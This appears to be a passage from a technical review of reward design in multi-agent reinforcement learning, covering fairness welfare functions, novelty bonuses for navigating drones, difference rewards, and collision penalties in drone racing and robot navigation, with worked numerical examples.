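With utilities of 4 and 2, the formula creates a different incentive from FEN's. The richer agent scores 3.9 and would score only 2 if it discarded its surplus. Discarding would benefit it only if β were above 1. The poorer agent scores −8 and would score 2 if it destroyed the richer agent's surplus.

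Hughes and colleagues observed this behaviour in a game with two separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The agent in the poorer room could press a button that removed all the remaining apples from the richer room. This reduced inequality but gave no one more apples. Ordinary agents left the button alone, but envious agents pressed it. In a similar game, guilty agents in the richer room pressed a button that reduced inequality by adding apples to the poorer room.

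### The levelling-down objection

If fairness means only equality, a world where everyone is equally badly off is fairer than one where people are well off to different degrees. Moral philosophers call this problem levelling down. The objection is that a change which harms some people and helps nobody cannot be an improvement. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that machine learning has adopted this strict egalitarianism by default, and that enforcing equality between groups has caused avoidable harm to everyone involved.

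One reply is that equality is one value among several, so going from 4 and 2 to 2 and 2 is better in one respect but worse overall. Some critics deny that it is better even in one respect. The paper cites Brown, who asks in reply what they mean by "better in a respect". A second, practical reply is that inequality can reduce output later. Nikolíc, Zuziak and Pournaras (2026), in *The Optimization Trilemma*, point out that people who bear more than their share of the inconvenience may stop taking part. A third reply replaces the aim of equality with extra weight for the worse off, so that taking from the better off has no value unless somebody else gains.

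A reward can weigh fairness against total utility by adding the total to λ times Jain's index. Suppose two agents have utilities of 4 and 2, and the first agent's falls to 2 with no gain to the other. The total falls by 2 and the index rises from 0.9 to 1, so the reward increases only if λ is above 20. Below that, the gain in fairness still counts but doesn't outweigh the lost utility. The threshold depends on the units. If the same utilities were recorded as 0.4 and 0.2, it would be 2, because rescaling changes the total but not the index.

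Differences in scale between the terms can make their weights hard to interpret. Nikolíc's team had 1,000 simulated agents choose between plans, such as when to run household appliances. Their cost function combined inefficiency, average discomfort and unfairness, measured as the standard deviation of discomfort. They tried 5,151 combinations of weights on each of three datasets. The inefficiency values were so much larger than the others that they dominated the sum unless their weight was close to zero. In the bike-sharing data, only 17 solutions were on the Pareto front. Rescaling the terms before weighting them would make the search more useful.

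### Building fairness into the objective

Welfare functions implement the third reply by combining all utilities into one score. Zimmer's team requires three properties of a fair welfare function. The score must stay the same if two users swap utilities. It must rise if some utility moves from a better-off user to a worse-off one and their order stays the same. It must also rise if someone gains and nobody loses. This last property rules out levelling down. Without it, Reuel and Ma (2024) explain in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, giving everyone nothing could score as well as giving everyone something.

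The best-known family is α-fairness, which adds up a transformed version of each utility x:

$$U_\alpha(x) = \frac{x^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha} \ \text{ for } \alpha \ne 1, \qquad U_1(x) = \log x$$

This α is unrelated to the envy weight. At α = 0, the score is total output, and as α grows it approaches max-min, which depends only on the worst-off user. The Eisenberg–Gale objective behind DISPATCH's assignments is the α = 1 case with a weight for each task. For the generalised Gini function from the previous section, the table uses weights of 1/2 for the lower utility and 1/4 for the higher.

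| Utilities | Total | Jain's index | α-fairness, α = 1 | Generalised Gini | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | 6 | 0.90 | 2.08 | 2.00 | 2.0 |
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.39 | 1.50 | 2.0 |
| 2.5 and 2.5 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.83 | 1.88 | 2.5 |
| 3 and 3 | 6 | 1.00 | 2.20 | 2.25 | 3.0 |

Both α-fairness and the generalised Gini function rank the allocation (2, 2) last. Pure max-min scores (2, 2) the same as (4, 2), so an agent trained on it has no reason to avoid waste. Adding a small positive weight on the richer user's utility breaks the tie. Max-min also ranks (2.5, 2.5) above (4, 2), although total output is one unit lower, because the worst-off user gets half a unit more.

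The parameter α determines how much output a designer is willing to lose for equality. If two users start with 4 and 2, an equal split is better at α = 1 as long as each gets more than 2.83, which allows a loss of up to 6% of the total. The acceptable loss rises to 11% at α = 2 and 33% under max-min. These percentages are easier to discuss with the people affected than the weight on a CV penalty. Reuel and Ma make the related point that designers can set α directly, but cannot precisely control how fair the outcome will be when they build the CV into a reward.

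Zimmer's team could not apply α-fairness directly to traffic lights because every reward was a penalty for waiting, and the logarithm of a negative number is undefined. They used the generalised Gini function instead.

A better objective also doesn't guarantee that agents will learn to maximise it. In the hunting game, agents with an ordinary policy network did worse on both total and equality than agents with two linked networks. The first linked network learns to maximise the agent's own return. The second receives the first one's suggested action and information about how neighbours are doing, and learns to maximise welfare. Agents rely mostly on the first network early in training and stop using it to choose actions directly by the halfway point. FEN's design is different, but under both designs agents learned to share more successfully when part of the system first learned to collect.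 With the generalised Gini function, the linked networks also achieved the shortest waiting times at the nine junctions.

### Fair at each step, over an episode or on average

All of these measures need a period over which to count utilities. Suppose agents A and B share one job for two episodes of four steps each. Only one can work at a time, each step of work earns a reward of 1, and handing over the job takes no time. The table shows the difference between the two agents' rewards under three plans.

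| Plan | Gap at each step | Gap after each episode | Gap between average totals | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A works all of episode 1, B all of episode 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| They swap after every step | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Nobody works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first plan is fair on average but leaves one agent with nothing in each episode. The second is fair over each episode. Only the third is fair at every step, and it gets there by lowering the rewards of better-off agents without raising anyone else's. A penalty for unequal rewards at each step would therefore discourage agents from doing a job that only one can do at a time, even if they took turns fairly.

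Zimmer's team apply the welfare function to each user's expected return. With Gini weights of 1/2 and 1/4, the first two plans both score 1.5, because A and B average 2 each. Scoring each episode and then averaging the scores gives 1.0 for the first plan and 1.5 for the second. Nikolíc's team cite a 2026 method by Chouaki and colleagues that also scores each episode first. Scoring in this order is better when going without for a whole episode does harm that a later episode cannot repair.

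Fairness over time requires memory, because the current state of the job alone doesn't show whose turn it is. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) points out that fairness often depends on the history of decisions and may need checking during the process as well as at the end. It distinguishes long-term, anytime and periodic fairness, among others. Two agents that swap turns every step would pass a check made after every second step, but would fail a check after the first step if it required exactly equal shares.

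A complete history grows with the length of the task. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes gradually discounting past rewards, which keeps the memory bounded. The paper presents this as the first known use of such discounting to learn fair behaviour, although the running totals in Cleanup and Harvest were already discounted in this way. Discounting also removes old inequalities from the record. If a running total shrinks by 10% per step, an agent that held the job for 50 steps and then went without for 50 has a total of only 0.05, almost the same as one that never worked. A designer who wants agents to make up for old inequalities needs slower discounting.

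### Adding fairness after training

Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation*, leave the training reward alone. In their method, GIFF, agents first learn Q-values for their own returns. A central program then adjusts these values when it allocates resources:

$$Q_{\text{GIFF}} = (1-\beta)\,Q + \beta\,(\Delta F + \delta\, F_{\text{adv}}\, \Delta Q)$$

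Here β is the weight on fairness, and ΔF is how much a fairness measure would improve if the agent received the value of its action. F_adv compares that improvement with the average improvement if other agents received the resource instead. ΔQ is how much better the action is for the agent than its worst option, and δ sets the strength of this correction.

The correction is needed because a welfare function always rises when an agent gains. Suppose two agents have 4 and 2, and a job adds 1. With α = 1, welfare rises by 0.22 if the richer agent takes the job and by 0.41 if the poorer one does. Both are positive, so without the correction the richer agent has no reason to leave the job to the poorer one. With the correction, F_adv is −0.18 for the richer agent and +0.18 for the poorer one.

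Kumar and Yeoh tested GIFF on 1,000 simulated ride-sharing vehicles, using real passenger requests from a morning in Manhattan. They compared it with an earlier method that adds incentives to even out the number of trips each driver gets. In a variant of that method that keeps only positive incentives, raising the fairness weight far enough made the number of trips per driver less equal than with no fairness adjustment. GIFF continued to reduce inequality as its fairness weight, β, rose. Kumar and Yeoh prove that raising β never lowers the sum of the separately estimated fairness gains in a single round of decisions, but this doesn't guarantee a fairer result over many rounds.

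They also used records from homelessness services to assign households to one of four kinds of help. The aim was to equalise predicted risk of becoming homeless again across groups, defined by one of 38 household features at a time. For 90% of the features, GIFF reduced inequality, measured by the Gini coefficient, by 60%. The researchers measured the harm to overall outcomes as the increase in total predicted returns to homelessness. A designer would also need to compare each group's risk before and after, because these two measures do not show whether risk fell for the worst-off groups or only rose for the others.

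The trade-off between equality and output was clearest when four agents shared one job for 100 steps. The agent holding the job must spend one step releasing it before another can take over, and no agent earns anything during that step. An agent that keeps the job throughout earns 100. If the agents swap after every step of work, they earn 50 in total, or 12.5 each on average. If each works for one long turn, they earn 96, or 24 each. In general, turns of k steps preserve about k/(k + 1) of the output but allow one agent to get up to k ahead. Making the agents equal by the end of the episode therefore reduces output by 4%, while keeping them nearly equal throughout halves it.

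GIFF found solutions close to the 96 with α-fairness and a small correction of about 0.1. With the generalised Gini function, high values of both β and δ made the agents swap constantly. Their shares were still equal, but each earned only about half as much as with long turns.

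## Drone teams paid for exploring

In a maze, the route to a goal often leads away from it at first, so a drone rewarded only for getting closer can get stuck behind a wall. In *Cooperative Multi-UAV Navigation in Complex Environments via Systematic Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Su and Aouf (2026) added a bonus for visiting new places, along with about a dozen other terms. They trained two simulated drones to fly through walled mazes, each to its own goal. The drones do not communicate. Each observes the direction and distance to its goal, its own recent movement, and a laser scanner's measurements of the distance to the nearest obstacle in eight directions.

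The reward at each step is the sum of both drones' individual terms and a team term. In the table, each w is a weight and d is the drone's distance to its goal.

| Individual term | Formula | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Best distance | $w_d\,\Delta d^*$ | Rewards getting closer to the goal than before |
| Remaining distance | $-w_p d$ | Penalises distance at every step |
| Narrow passage | $w_p d\,\beta\kappa + w_c\kappa$ | Offsets part of the distance penalty, and adds a bonus, in confined spaces where the goal is out of sight |
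| Novelty | $w_n/\sqrt{n+1}$ | Shrinks with n, the number of visits to the current grid cell |
| Loop penalty | $-w_\ell \max(0, \rho_0-\rho)$ | Applies when too small a share ρ of recently visited cells are distinct |
| Proximity penalty | Two deductions | Grows as the drone passes each of two warning distances from an obstacle |
| Alignment | $w_{\text{align}}\,\alpha + w_{\text{prog}}\,\Delta p\,\alpha$ | Rewards flying towards a visible goal (α is 1 straight towards it and −1 straight away) |
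| Stagnation penalty | $-w_{\text{opt}}$ | Applies when a detector finds the drone hovering, repeating itself, blocked or wandering |
| Collision and arrival | Fixed amounts | Penalises crashes; rewards making progress, getting near the goal and arriving |

The team term is

$$r^{\text{team}} = c_1 s - c_2\delta - c_3\frac{\Delta T}{T} + b$$

Here s is the progress of whichever drone has made less, δ is the gap between the drones' distances, and ΔT is the difference between their arrival times, divided by the episode length T. The last part, b, contains bonuses for milestones that both drones reach and a penalty for collisions.

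### Terms that overlap or conflict

A drone that revisits explored areas gets a smaller novelty bonus and incurs the loop penalty. It also incurs the stagnation penalty, because one of the detector's four conditions is the same threshold ρ₀. Even more terms reward a drone for approaching a visible goal, including both distance terms, both alignment terms, the milestones and the team's progress. So no single weight shows how strong either incentive is.

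Other terms also conflict. The novelty term encourages detours, while the distance penalty discourages them. When a moving obstacle blocks the way, the collision and proximity penalties encourage waiting, but a drone that waits too long incurs the stagnation penalty. A drone receives the bonus for narrow passages at every step it stays in one, like the bonus for standing next to the parcel in the corridor example. Whether staying is worthwhile depends on the penalties for hovering and distance.

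The best-distance term avoids the fault that made the simulated cyclist ride in circles. If it counts only improvements, its undiscounted total cannot exceed the starting distance, however often the drone goes back and forth. The alignment terms are easier to exploit. The first depends on direction but not on speed, so a drone that approaches at half speed collects it for twice as many steps. The second multiplies progress by alignment. When a drone flies straight away from its goal, both factors are negative, so their product is positive. Retreating would earn as much from this term as approaching, unless the code sets negative values to zero.

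### Whether a fast drone gains by waiting

The team term lowers the reward when one drone gets ahead. The faster drone cannot raise s, which depends on the slower one, and its lead increases both the distance gap and the difference in arrival times. Waiting also lowers the reward, because it delays the arrival bonus and prolongs the distance penalty. However, the stagnation penalty applies only beyond a set distance from the goal, so a waiting drone loses the least reward just short of the goal.

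Su and Aouf do not list their reward weights, so this example uses their discount factor of 0.99 with invented weights. The fast drone can arrive on step 60 and the slow one on step 100 of a 200-step episode, and arrival is worth 10. If the fast drone hovers beside its goal until step 100, its arrival bonus loses 1.83 in discounted value. The formula fits two versions of the penalty for different arrival times. If the penalty applies once, when the second drone arrives, waiting avoids a penalty of 0.074 × c₃, so it is worthwhile only if c₃ is above about 25. If the penalty applies at every step after the first arrival and grows with the delay, waiting avoids 1.74 × c₃, and a c₃ just above 1 is enough.

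Such waiting doesn't get the slow drone to its goal any sooner. It is useful only if the drones are meant to arrive at the same time.

The paper does not show whether the drones learned to wait. Su and Aouf list the arrival gap among their four measures but report neither its values nor hovering times. If the drones did wait, the reward would not be the only possible cause, because during training they also imitate their own past successes, and the program stores a joint success as an example only if the two arrivals were at most 100 steps apart. A drone has no information about its teammate's progress, so it could at best learn a habit of waiting on certain routes.

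### What the drone experiments tested

Multi-agent soft actor-critic (MASAC) trains a separate policy for each drone with a central estimator of returns. The drones train in a series of mazes and advance only if they reach a minimum success rate and stay within a maximum collision rate. The program then retests them on earlier mazes, and 40% of later episodes take place in mazes they have already mastered.

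When the detector finds a drone stuck, a program separate from the reward overrides the policy and steers the drone towards open, rarely visited space.

| Method | Success, training maze 5 | Collisions, maze 5 | Success, unseen maze | Collisions, unseen maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 80% | 5% | 75% | 10% |
| MASAC without the additions | 50% | 40% | 45% | 40% |
| MAPPO | 55% | 20% | 30% | 35% |

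Each figure comes from 20 episodes, so a single episode changes it by 5 percentage points. A successful episode can also include collisions. In maze 4, the drones succeeded in 16 of 20 episodes and collided in 8, so at least 4 successes included a collision. The drones could still advance, because the collision limit for that maze was 40%.

Su and Aouf removed the system's main mechanisms one at a time and retrained it each time. Without the override, the drones hardly ever succeeded in the first 800 episodes, and their success rate was only about 40% by the end. The novelty bonus and the penalties for loops and stagnation apparently stayed in place, so these terms alone did not reliably get the drones out of dead ends. Success in the unseen maze fell from 75% to 25% when a single part replaced the four specialised parts of each policy. But no experiment removed a reward term, so the effect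 of the novelty bonus is unknown.

### How a novelty bonus can outbid the task

Exploration bonuses come from the agent's own experience. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) gives the usual form, in which the total reward is the task reward plus a weighted bonus. Some bonuses reward surprise, measured by how badly the agent predicted what it would see next. Others, like the drones' bonus, reward the agent for going to places it has seldom visited.

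With a weight of 1 and a count that starts at 0, successive visits to a cell earn 1, 0.71, 0.58 and so on, falling to 0.1 on the hundredth visit. A hundred steps in one cell earn 18.6 in total, while a hundred different cells earn 100. The bonus encourages a drone to visit new cells, and it fades as the area becomes familiar.

Suppose the drone is next to its goal, arrival is worth 10 and the discount factor is 0.99. Each step of delay lowers the value of arrival by 0.1. Leaving the other terms aside, the drone gains the most from waiting if it hovers for 99 steps, until the bonus for its cell has fallen to 0.1, and then enters the goal. It would gain even more by touring unvisited cells, where each step earns ten times the loss from delay.

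This incentive eventually disappears if the counts carry over between episodes, but if they reset to zero, delaying remains the best policy however long training continues. Su and Aouf describe the counts as cumulative but do not specify whether they reset. *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals* (2026) warns that agents can collect rewards by cycling through a few states unless the record of visited states is permanent. Its agents explore software and earn a reward when an action runs new program code. The record lasts across episodes, so the rewards become rarer as exploration continues.

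A bonus that counts observations can also reward an agent for watching random changes. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026), an agent can inspect something informative or keep a random display running. Over a long enough period, the same 1/√(n+1) bonus favours the display, because the display keeps producing observations with low counts. The drones' bonus counts positions instead, so a moving obstacle does not make a familiar cell look new.

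### When two drones make the same discovery

Each drone in Su and Aouf's system has its own table of visits, so both can receive the full bonus for the same cell. A shared table would prevent this, but each drone's bonus would then be lowered by its teammate's visits. The drone cannot observe those visits, and the pattern of visits changes as the teammate learns.

Researchers have tried opposite ways to combine novelty across a team. The "minimum" reward in *Coordinated Exploration via Intrinsic Rewards for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) scores a place by its novelty to the agent that knows it best, so an agent earns nothing for ground that a teammate knows well. *Settling Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordinated Exploration by Novelty Sharing* (2024) gives every agent the sum of all agents' novelty. An agent can then detect when a teammate has found something new, but it is harder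 to work out who found it. The sum also misses some discoveries, such as when two agents stand in familiar places that they have rarely occupied at the same time.

Difference rewards measure what each agent adds:

$$D_i = G(z) - G(z_{-i})$$

G is the team's score, z describes what all the agents did, and z₋ᵢ is z without agent i. Suppose two drones each survey six cells, and G is the number of different cells they survey in total. In the novelty column, each drone gets 1 for every cell that is new to it.

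| Routes | Team's score | Separate novelty bonus, each | Difference reward, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Three cells in common | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Identical | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The novelty bonuses are the same for all three plans, but the difference rewards fall as the drones duplicate more of each other's work. When their routes are identical, the team surveys six cells but each drone gets a difference reward of zero, because removing either one would leave the same six cells surveyed.

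Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, subtracted from the team reward the average reward the team would get if the agent redrew its action from its own policy while the others' actions stayed fixed. They proved that, because this average does not depend on the action the agent took, subtracting it reduces the variance of the learning update without changing its average.

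On small grids, agents with exact difference rewards learned good policies at every team size tested. Computing these rewards requires knowing the reward function or having a simulator that can replay the step with a different action. When a neural network estimated the reward function instead, agents did nearly as well as with exact rewards in a pursuit task but fell behind in larger teams of rovers. Difference rewards also do not correct a badly chosen team score G. If G includes a novelty bonus that outweighs the reward for arrival, agents still have an incentive to put exploring first.

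They offer little help when a task needs several agents at once. If a site requires three rovers and only two are there, the team scores zero with or without either of them. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* replaces the team's score with a measure of how familiar an agent's observation is. A fixed random network compresses every agent's observation into four numbers, and the program joins these into a description of the team. It then makes a second version in which one agent's latest observation is replaced by its previous one. For both versions, it counts how many of that agent's stored observations lie nearby, with a search radius set by the whole team's descriptions. The raw reward is

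$$r_i = \psi(n_{\text{actual}}+1) - \psi(n_{\text{previous}}+1)$$

where ψ, the digamma function, grows roughly like a logarithm. The paper describes this as favouring observations that fit the team's behaviour, but its procedure reverses the sign and then makes the result positive. An agent that moves from an observation with seven neighbours to one with a single neighbour earns 1.78, while the opposite move earns 0.19. An agent whose observation doesn't change still earns 0.69 per step. In the rover task, the program multiplies the reward by a site's value when a rover is in range. This might help by keeping rovers at a site until others arrive, but in a task that one agent can finish alone it could reward loitering.

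In the hardest test, teams of three to six rovers had to observe a single site together. Rovers rewarded only for the variety of their own observations failed, while those given the counterfactual reward learned the task. Adding the individual bonus to the counterfactual reward sped up learning when there were two sites, but helped less when there was one. The experiments include no comparison with difference rewards or shared counts, and the neighbour-based estimates become less accurate as teams grow.

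### Removing the bonus from the final policy

The simplest remedy is to reduce the bonus's weight to zero during training. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) describe a method that does this, PIES, in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*. By the end, the agents train only on the task reward, so the bonus no longer affects which policy is best. However, the bonus helps for only part of the training, and a team may have settled on a poor equilibrium before it fades. Lowering the weight only until the agents stop misbehaving gives no general guarantee that the best policy for the task remains the best under the combined reward.

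Forbes and colleagues keep the bonus but later subtract it from the agent's reward. If U_t is the discounted sum of bonuses from step t to the end of the episode, the bonus at step t is U_t − γU_{t+1}, which has the form of potential-based shaping with −U as the potential. Only the end of the episode needs correcting. Their first method, PBIM, gives the bonuses as usual and subtracts them all on the last step, dividing each by γ once for every step since it was given. With a discount factor of 0.9, bonuses of 1 on the first three steps require a deduction of 3.72 on the fourth. Discounted to the start, the bonuses and the deduction are both worth 2.71.

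A more general method, GRM, can take back each bonus sooner, for example after ten steps. Both methods preserve the best policies if a bonus doesn't depend on the agent's later actions. Bonuses based on visit counts meet this condition, but some other exploration bonuses don't.

The main test was a grid world in which an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, and the bonus was a weight divided by the number of visits to the current position. With a discount factor of 0.995 and a weight of 0.02, an agent gains by waiting a step on any tile it has visited only once or twice. The table gives the average number of steps per episode at the end of training for two weights. "Centred" means the researchers first subtracted the average bonus.

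| Bonus | Weight 0.02 | Weight 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 635 (did not learn) | 635 (did not learn) |
| Ordinary bonus | 60.5 | 62.0 |
| Repaid at the end | 636 (did not learn) | 635 (did not learn) |
| Repaid at the end, centred | 51.8 | 51.2 |
| Repaid after 10 steps | 37.6 | 37.6 |
| Repaid after 10 steps, centred | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| Repaid after 1 step | 635 (did not learn) | 35.7 |
| Repaid after 1 step, centred | 36.3 | 37.5 |

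The ordinary bonus made the task learnable, but the agent still took over 20 more steps than necessary. Deducting the bonus after ten steps eliminated these extra steps. All six deduction schemes have the same guarantee, yet two failed at least once. Forbes and colleagues suggest that a large deduction at the end of an episode initially teaches an agent that the end is bad, even though the goal is there.

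In a simpler task that needed no bonus, agents without one found the shortest path in about 500 episodes, while those with an ordinary surprise bonus took about 4,000 to reach similar rewards. A follow-up, *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), reports that the repayment methods fail in complex environments with extremely rare rewards. Its method, ADOPS, lets the total bonus depend on the agent's action as long as the best action stays the same. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, ADOPS does this by correcting the bonus during training.

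*Using Assistance Rewards Without Introducing Bias* (Yang, Meyer and de Nijs, 2025) presents MATE, a method that keeps the rewards separate instead of adding them together. Each agent learns one policy for the task reward and one for each extra reward. A controller trained only on the task reward chooses which policy acts at each step. All the policies learn from the resulting experience, so the task policy can learn to repeat successes that an exploring policy discovers.

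Yang and colleagues tested MATE in a StarCraft battle between small teams of marines, with a task reward of 1 for winning and an extra reward for damage dealt. Agents trained on the damage reward, alone or added to the task reward, won about half their battles because they had no incentive to protect themselves. MATE won almost all its battles, as did IRAT, an earlier method that also keeps separate policies. Yang and colleagues state that MATE converges to the best policy when used with methods such as Q-learning that store values in a table. This guarantee is no stronger than that of the underlying learning method, and Q-learning did not always find the best equilibrium in the coordination game.

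### How the rest of the reward changes the effect

An exploration bonus can help under one task reward and hurt under another. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) trained single agents to follow an invisible path that changed every episode. A wrong step sent the agent back to the start, so it had to explore and remember what it found. The researchers compared two bonuses, E3B and NovelD, which both reward novelty within an episode. These are the success rates for agents with RetNet memory networks, averaged over ten training runs.

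| Task reward | No bonus | E3B | NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 16% | 56% | 53% |
| Success, with a small penalty for leaving the path | 0% | 55% | 57% |
| Progress along the path | 75% | 61% | 78% |
| Success, with a small reward for revisiting tiles | 7% | 55% | 53% |

The penalty did not change the best policy, since an agent that has learned the path never leaves it. Without a bonus, however, agents learned to stay on familiar safe squares until time ran out, and none of the agents whose records the researchers checked reached the goal in 20 million steps. Both bonuses solved this problem, even though NovelD's was only about 0.3 times the size of the penalty. Collision penalties could have a similar effect on drones. When Su and Aouf removed the imitation of past successes, their drones collided less than in the other reduced versions but almost never succeeded in the first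 800 episodes.

The third row matters for the drones because their reward already contains several progress terms. When the task reward directly guided the agent along the path, adding E3B lowered success for four of the five types of memory network. NovelD, which gives a bonus only on the first visit to a state in each episode, did less harm. With the success-only reward, raising E3B's weight from 0.03 to 0.1 reduced success to zero for both networks tested, though each had only one short training run.

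## Racing drones and other robots penalised for collisions

A racing drone can often save time by flying closer to a rival, but doing so raises the risk of a crash. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained drones to race around a 75-metre indoor track with seven gates, at speeds of up to 22 metres per second. Each drone observes its own movement, the next two gates, and its rivals' positions and velocities, and chooses its thrust and rotation 50 times per second. Its reward at each step is the sum of four terms.

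| Term | Reward per step | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Metres gained towards the next gate | Rewards speed along the track |
| Body rate | −0.005 × rotation speed | Discourages violent turning |
| Ranking | 0.01 for first place, down to 0.0025 for last of four | Rewards being ahead |
| Proximity | $-(0.01\,v + 1)\,e^{-7g}$ | Penalises flying very close to a rival |

In the proximity term, v is the drone's speed and g is the gap left before contact, in units of 10 cm. The term applies only when the gap is below 10 cm. A typical simulated lap takes about 5 seconds, so a drone averages 15 metres per second and earns about 0.3 per step from progress. At that speed, the proximity penalty exceeds the progress reward only when the gap is below 2 cm. The drone also moves 30 cm between steps, so it could cross a rival's path without incurring the penalty, and the term mainly affects drones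 that fly side by side.

### What a crash costs a racing drone

Most collisions end the episode, and the drone receives a separate penalty on the final step. For hitting another drone, this penalty is 1 plus 0.01 times the speed at impact. The constant discourages even gentle collisions, and the speed term penalises faster ones more, as in the proximity term. But speed hardly matters here, since the penalty is 1.05 at 5 metres per second and 1.20 at 20. The formula also uses each drone's own speed, so two drones that brush against each other while flying side by side receive the same penalty as two that collide head-on at the same speed. The penalty for hitting a wall includes speed without the 0.01 factor, and the penalty for hitting a gate grows with the square of the distance by which the drone missed the opening.

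A crash reduces the return mainly by ending the episode. With a reward of 0.3 per step and the discount factor of 0.985 that Geles and colleagues used, the lost future progress is worth 0.3 / 0.015 = 20. The collision penalty adds about 1.15, which is less than four steps of progress and seems far too small to deter a crash on its own. It makes up only about 5% of the total loss of about 21. Raising the discount factor to 0.99 would increase that loss to about 31 without changing any safety term.

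In training, a random 10% of collisions between drones did not end the episode, because real drones sometimes stay in the air after a light contact and the drones had to learn to recover.

### Lap time against finishing the race

In 64,000 simulated four-drone races comparing several training methods, drones trained alone were the fastest, averaging 4.93 seconds a lap, but they failed to finish most of their races. The best method was league-play, in which a drone trains against earlier versions of itself and a fixed pool of 20 other policies. Drones trained this way averaged 4.96 seconds a lap and completed more of their races than drones trained by any other method. Drones that trained only against their own earlier versions averaged 5.06 seconds and completed about 80% of their races.

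The penalties therefore explain only part of why the drones avoid collisions. Four drones that learned together in the same races avoided one another almost perfectly, but when copies of one such drone raced each other, they completed only about 60% of the race, because they had learned the habits of particular partners. Drones trained through league play completed about 90% of the race when four copies competed and 56% when eight did, which was more drones than in any training race.

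Geles and colleagues also varied the coefficient of 0.01 that multiplies speed in both the proximity term and the penalty for hitting another drone. Lower values made the drones faster but more likely to crash, and higher values made them slower and safer. Both formulas keep the constant of 1 whatever the coefficient, so the experiment does not show how drones would race without these penalties.

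The league-play policy then controlled real drones in races against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion. Completion is the average share of a three-lap race's 21 gates that a pilot passed before crashing.

| Race | Pilot | Completion | Best finishing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Trained policy | 100% | 16.07 s |
| Alone | Schaepper | 100% | 17.11 s |
| One drone against Schaepper | Trained policy | 100% | 16.28 s |
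| One drone against Schaepper | Schaepper | 53% | 17.09 s |
| Three drones against Schaepper | Trained policy | 92% | 16.64 s |
| Three drones against Schaepper | Schaepper | 58% | 25.78 s |
| Four drones, no human | Trained policy | 91% | 16.81 s |

Schaepper flew only nine races against the drones. He also steered using an onboard camera, while a motion-capture system gave the policy the position and velocity of every competitor. He explained that falling behind early forces a human pilot to take riskier lines to catch up. The trained policy had little reason to take more risks when behind, because its reward for gaining a place was small and did not depend on how far behind the drone was.

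Whether the policy's caution is desirable depends on how a race is scored. In the simulated races, the drones trained alone crashed most but also won most often, so a designer might prefer them if only first place counted.

### A penalty is a price

Suppose a risky move gains an agent G, a crash costs it C in total, and the move raises the probability of a crash by p. The expected loss is pC, so an agent that maximises its return takes the risk whenever

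$$p < \frac{G}{C}$$

If a crash loses a drone 21 in reward, squeezing past a rival to gain one metre, worth 1, is worthwhile as long as it raises the probability of a crash by less than about 5 percentage points. Gaining a place without flying any faster adds only 0.0025 per step, or 0.17 in discounted value, so it justifies an added risk of at most 0.8 percentage points. If collisions never ended the episode, the drone would lose only the penalty of 1.15, and gaining one metre would justify an 87% chance of a collision.

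Risks that are each worth taking can together produce a low finishing rate. A drone that accepts a 4% chance of crashing at each of the 21 gates finishes only 0.96²¹ ≈ 42% of its races.

*Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (2026) shows how much a policy's performance can depend on how collisions are penalised. Its agents explored an area divided into sectors and incurred a severe penalty for each collision, but could then carry on. The researchers later tested the same policies, without retraining, under a rule that stopped an agent permanently when it collided. The policy that had explored the most sectors fell from 20.4 to 11.5. A policy trained with a different method, which avoided obstacles better, fell only from 19.4 to 13.6, overtaking the first.

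Comparing a penalty with the bonus for success can also mislead. *SRL-MPC* (2026), a method for steering robots through crowds, sets the collision penalty above the arrival bonus so that robots do not rely on unsafe behaviour. Leaving other terms aside, an attempt with bonus B and collision penalty C is better than doing nothing if the probability of collision, p, is below B / (B + C). When C is only slightly larger than B, that limit is just under 50%. Even a penalty ten times the bonus allows a risk of about 9%.

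Even a simple penalty can help a lot when safe behaviour barely interferes with the robot's task. In *ContactRL* (2025), a robot that touches people as part of its work exceeded a force limit of 50 newtons in 52% of trials when trained only to reach its target. Adding a safety term cut this to 13% without making the robot slower. With further terms for smooth movement and for slowing down near the target, the rate fell to 0.2%.

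### When standing still is the best policy

A larger collision penalty can lead agents to do nothing instead of moving more carefully, since both avoid crashes. Suppose a robot earns 10 for crossing a doorway, loses 20 if it crashes and earns nothing if it waits outside. Its return from trying to cross depends on its skill.

| Robot | Probability of a crash | Return from trying | Return from waiting |
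|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 60% | −8 | 0 |
| Trained | 5% | 8.5 | 0 |

Waiting is the better policy for the untrained robot once the penalty exceeds 6.7, but for the trained robot only once it exceeds 190. With a penalty of 20, the robot may therefore stop trying before it has practised enough to cross safely, even though crossing is the best policy in the long run.

A collision penalty can also be too high for simulated crowds. In *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds* (2022), pedestrians reached their destinations most reliably with a penalty of around 0.05, and less reliably with higher or lower values. Agents that learn caution first can also be slow to learn their task. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Imagined Potential Games*, trained agents to get past others in places such as a hallway wide enough for only one. After learning to give way, the agents took a long time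 to learn to reach their goals.

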